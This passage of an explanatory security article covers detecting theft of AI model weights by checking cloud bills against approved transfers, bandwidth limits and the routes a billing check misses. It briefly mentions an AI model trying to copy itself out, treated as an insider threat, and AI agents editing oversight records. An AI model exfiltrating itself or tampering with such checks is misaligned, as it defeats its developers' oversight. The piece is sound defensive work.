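AWS gives no test results for these queries. It acknowledges that the transfer results are harder to interpret than the others, and tells security staff to work with development teams. That is sensible for most companies, because engineers usually know why a server sent so much data. At an AI developer, the engineer who can explain a transfer may have stolen the weights, or an intruder may control that engineer's account. The security team should confirm any explanation with a second person and an independent record.

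### The list of approved transfers

Developers that follow security guidance should already have much of this list. RAND's level 3 calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights, and allows no more than 20 people to make copies. Anthropic employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

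Approval to use the weights doesn't necessarily specify how much data should leave. For staff to reconcile transfers with the bill, each entry in the transfer log also needs the size of the files, the sending account, the destination and the expected hours. Staff should make the entry before the transfer starts. If they can add entries afterwards without anyone noticing, a thief could do the same to explain away a theft.

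For the same reason, people outside the engineering accounts should own the list, the billing view and the alerts, and AI agents that work in those accounts shouldn't be able to edit them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working out how developers could reach RAND's level 5.

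Comparing the billed volume with the approved volume can't reveal a thief who redirects an approved transfer, because the expected number of gigabytes still leaves. The receiving site should therefore confirm how many bytes arrived and check the file's hash against the original's. If the bill shows that a copy left but the receiving site never got it, the developer has a serious problem even though the two volumes match.

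Each day, the team should save the billing rows, the query results and that day's version of the approved list in locked storage in a separate account. Without the old list, an investigator working months later could see that 4 terabytes had left but not how much of it the developer had expected.

### One day's reconciliation

For each account and type of movement, the calculation is:

surplus = billed gigabytes − approved transfers − routine traffic

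The figures below are for an invented Tuesday at a developer that uses AWS. One copy of the 2.1-terabyte model appears on the bill as about 1,956 gigabytes, assuming the bill counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes.

| Account and movement | Billed | Approved | Routine | Surplus | Investigate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, to the internet | 3,996 | 1,956 | 40 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Weights, to another region | 1,958 | 1,956 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
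| Checkpoints, to another region | 61,200 | 60,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Customer service, to the internet | 8,450 | 0 | 8,400 | 50 | 500 |

The developer had approved one copy to a data centre outside AWS and one to another AWS region. Traffic to the other region was as expected, but about twice the approved amount went to the internet. The surplus of 2,000 gigabytes is only 2.6 per cent of all the traffic in the table, but 20 times the level at which the team investigates this row.

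AWS's original query would rank this row third of the four at list prices, below the checkpoints and the customer service traffic, but sorting by surplus puts it first.

The 100-gigabyte threshold is meant to catch compressed copies of the model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight, because such models still perform fairly well. That would reduce this model to about 489 billed gigabytes. For a larger margin, RAND suggests assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the full files, or about 196 gigabytes here. A threshold set just below the size of the original files would miss copies of either size.

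### Following up the surplus

The surplus could be a theft or an approved transfer that failed and started again. The team can work through the possibilities in this order:

1. Check the figure. Run the query again, look for a billing fault announced by AWS, and make sure that the approved transfer didn't begin before midnight universal time on Monday.
2. Compare it with known files. Here 2,000 ÷ 1,956 is 1.02, which fits one complete copy plus a little network overhead.
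3. Find the hour and the machine. In this example, the hourly rows show that the approved copy left between 14:00 and 15:00. The surplus left between 03:00 and 04:00, from a server that isn't on the approved list.
4. Find the destination. AWS recommends comparing the billing rows with flow logs and CloudTrail records.
5. Ask both people who approved the day's transfer, and ask the receiving data centre how many copies arrived.
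6. If nobody can explain the surplus within an hour, treat it as a theft. Cancel the credentials involved, block the route, save the logs and contact AWS.

A restarted transfer would look different at the third step because the extra gigabytes would normally leave the approved server soon after the first attempt, and the flow log would show the same destination. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when an unapproved server sends a model-sized amount of data 11 hours before the approved copy.

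The one-hour limit is a suggestion, but the developer should choose some limit in advance. Otherwise the team may spend days trying to be certain while the thief still has access to other models.

### Limiting how much can leave

A limit on outgoing bandwidth could stop the same theft before it finishes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it, whatever method they used.

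RAND suggests several such limits. The table applies them to the 2.1-terabyte model and to a 525-gigabyte four-bit copy, assuming a thief could use the whole allowance.

| Limit suggested by RAND | Allowance for this model | Time to take a full copy | Time to take a four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, for one kind of staff access: under 1% of the weights a year | 21 GB a year | 100 years | 25 years |
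| Level 4, for all network connections: about 5% of the weights a year | 105 GB a year | 20 years | 5 years |
| Level 5, for an isolated network: 50 GB a month by any means | 600 GB a year | 42 months | 10.5 months |

The level 5 allowance covers drives and documents as well as network traffic, so it is stricter than it looks next to the others. Several people must review everything that leaves, and the lower levels' controls still apply.

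One of RAND's level 3 examples is harder to reconcile with RAND's own limit. It gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and suggests a maximum of 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, far more than 1 per cent of any current model. An intruder would need to control many of them, but a developer should limit the whole group's output as well as each person's.

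Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The invented developer's customer service traffic, at 8,400 gigabytes a day, would use up a year's level 4 allowance in less than 20 minutes, which helps explain the second view.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution. Text compresses much better than model weights, so a developer can tighten the limit on outgoing data without reducing what customers receive. The most capable model could also send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected area, and the weaker model would write the full reply. This might work for some services, but the developer would have to rebuild how it serves customers.

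In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by designing for training and internal use. Their network has no outside connection, and the weights sit in smaller enclaves within it. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. Developers can reduce the bandwidth they need by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's lengthy reasoning before sending its answer. If the necessary output is still not much smaller than the weights, Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls.

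The draft also recommends bandwidth accounting (measuring how much data crosses the boundary), but only as an addition to the hardware limit. This priority is sound because the hardware limit works even if nobody checks the records that could reveal a theft. However, the draft doesn't report a test of the whole design, and it notes that significant revisions are expected.

By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced what it called preliminary egress controls. It said the system could detect unusual bandwidth use and block the suspicious traffic, and it expected eventually to set limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It didn't publish the limits or say how often the system had blocked anything. Introducing the controls also forced Anthropic to learn how data left its systems. Drawing up a list of approved transfers should have a similar benefit, even if checking bills against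 it never reveals a theft.

A developer with a bandwidth limit can use its bill to check that the limit works. If the limit allows 105 gigabytes a year and AWS bills the account that holds the model weights for 2,000 gigabytes in a day, either the limit has failed or someone has found a way around it. Exceptions deserve particular attention because temporary permission for a large transfer could easily remain in place after the work ends. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next tasks.

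### What the bill adds against a state

Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Anthropic's 2025 controls had a narrower aim, which excluded state attackers that target the company specifically. A daily billing query wouldn't stop an operation as large as the one Thiergart and colleagues describe. But even an attacker who had taken over every system the developer runs, including its bandwidth controls and logs, could keep the theft off the cloud provider's record only by using another route or also breaking into the provider.

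If the developer learned of the theft a day later, it could still warn its government, look for the intruder elsewhere in its network, and stop assuming that it alone controlled who could use the model.

The table shows where the check would fail and what else could fill the gap.

| How the weights leave | Why the billing check may miss it | Record or control that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone carries out a drive | No data crosses the network | Drive inventory, searches and entry records |
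| An unpriced route | The bill may show no charge or no quantity | Flow logs and storage metrics |
| A network at the developer's own data centre | There is no provider bill | Byte counters on every outside line |
| An intruder or employee at the provider | The copy may bypass the customer's meter | Encryption keys the provider doesn't hold |
| Small amounts over a long period | Each day looks normal | Monthly and yearly totals, and a bandwidth limit |

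Traffic counters at a data centre should also cover the management network, which staff use to control machines remotely. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 security experts, warns that stolen weights could leave through the management network, the main network or a covert channel. The weight files are large, which makes them harder to move secretly by any of these routes.

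Physical removal could become a larger gap as network security improves. Under Thiergart and colleagues' design, any transfer too large for an enclave's bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media, perhaps every day if training spans several sites. Staff would then regularly carry drives large enough to hold a model. At level 5, RAND instead recommends that each device hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 21 gigabytes for this model. A developer that needs larger drives can reconcile shipments much as it would network traffic, by matching each drive's serial number and contents with an approval and a receipt.

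Protecting weights from the provider is harder. Storage encryption helps, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND recommends confidential computing, which decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor. In 2024 RAND noted that the versions for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks, and in 2026 Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial products still left such attacks out of scope. RAND also doubts that standard cloud services can meet level 4, though a more specialised service might. A developer that moves its weights into its own isolated facility would depend less on the provider, but it would lose the provider's separate count of the data leaving.

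Slow copying is the easiest of these gaps to narrow. A daily threshold of 100 gigabytes could miss a full copy spread over 20 days, or a four-bit copy spread over five. If the team also investigates whenever the surplus reaches 300 gigabytes over any 30 days, a thief trying to avoid an investigation would need more than six months for the full copy and about seven weeks for the four-bit copy. A yearly total would narrow the gap further, and the team could easily calculate it from figures it already keeps.
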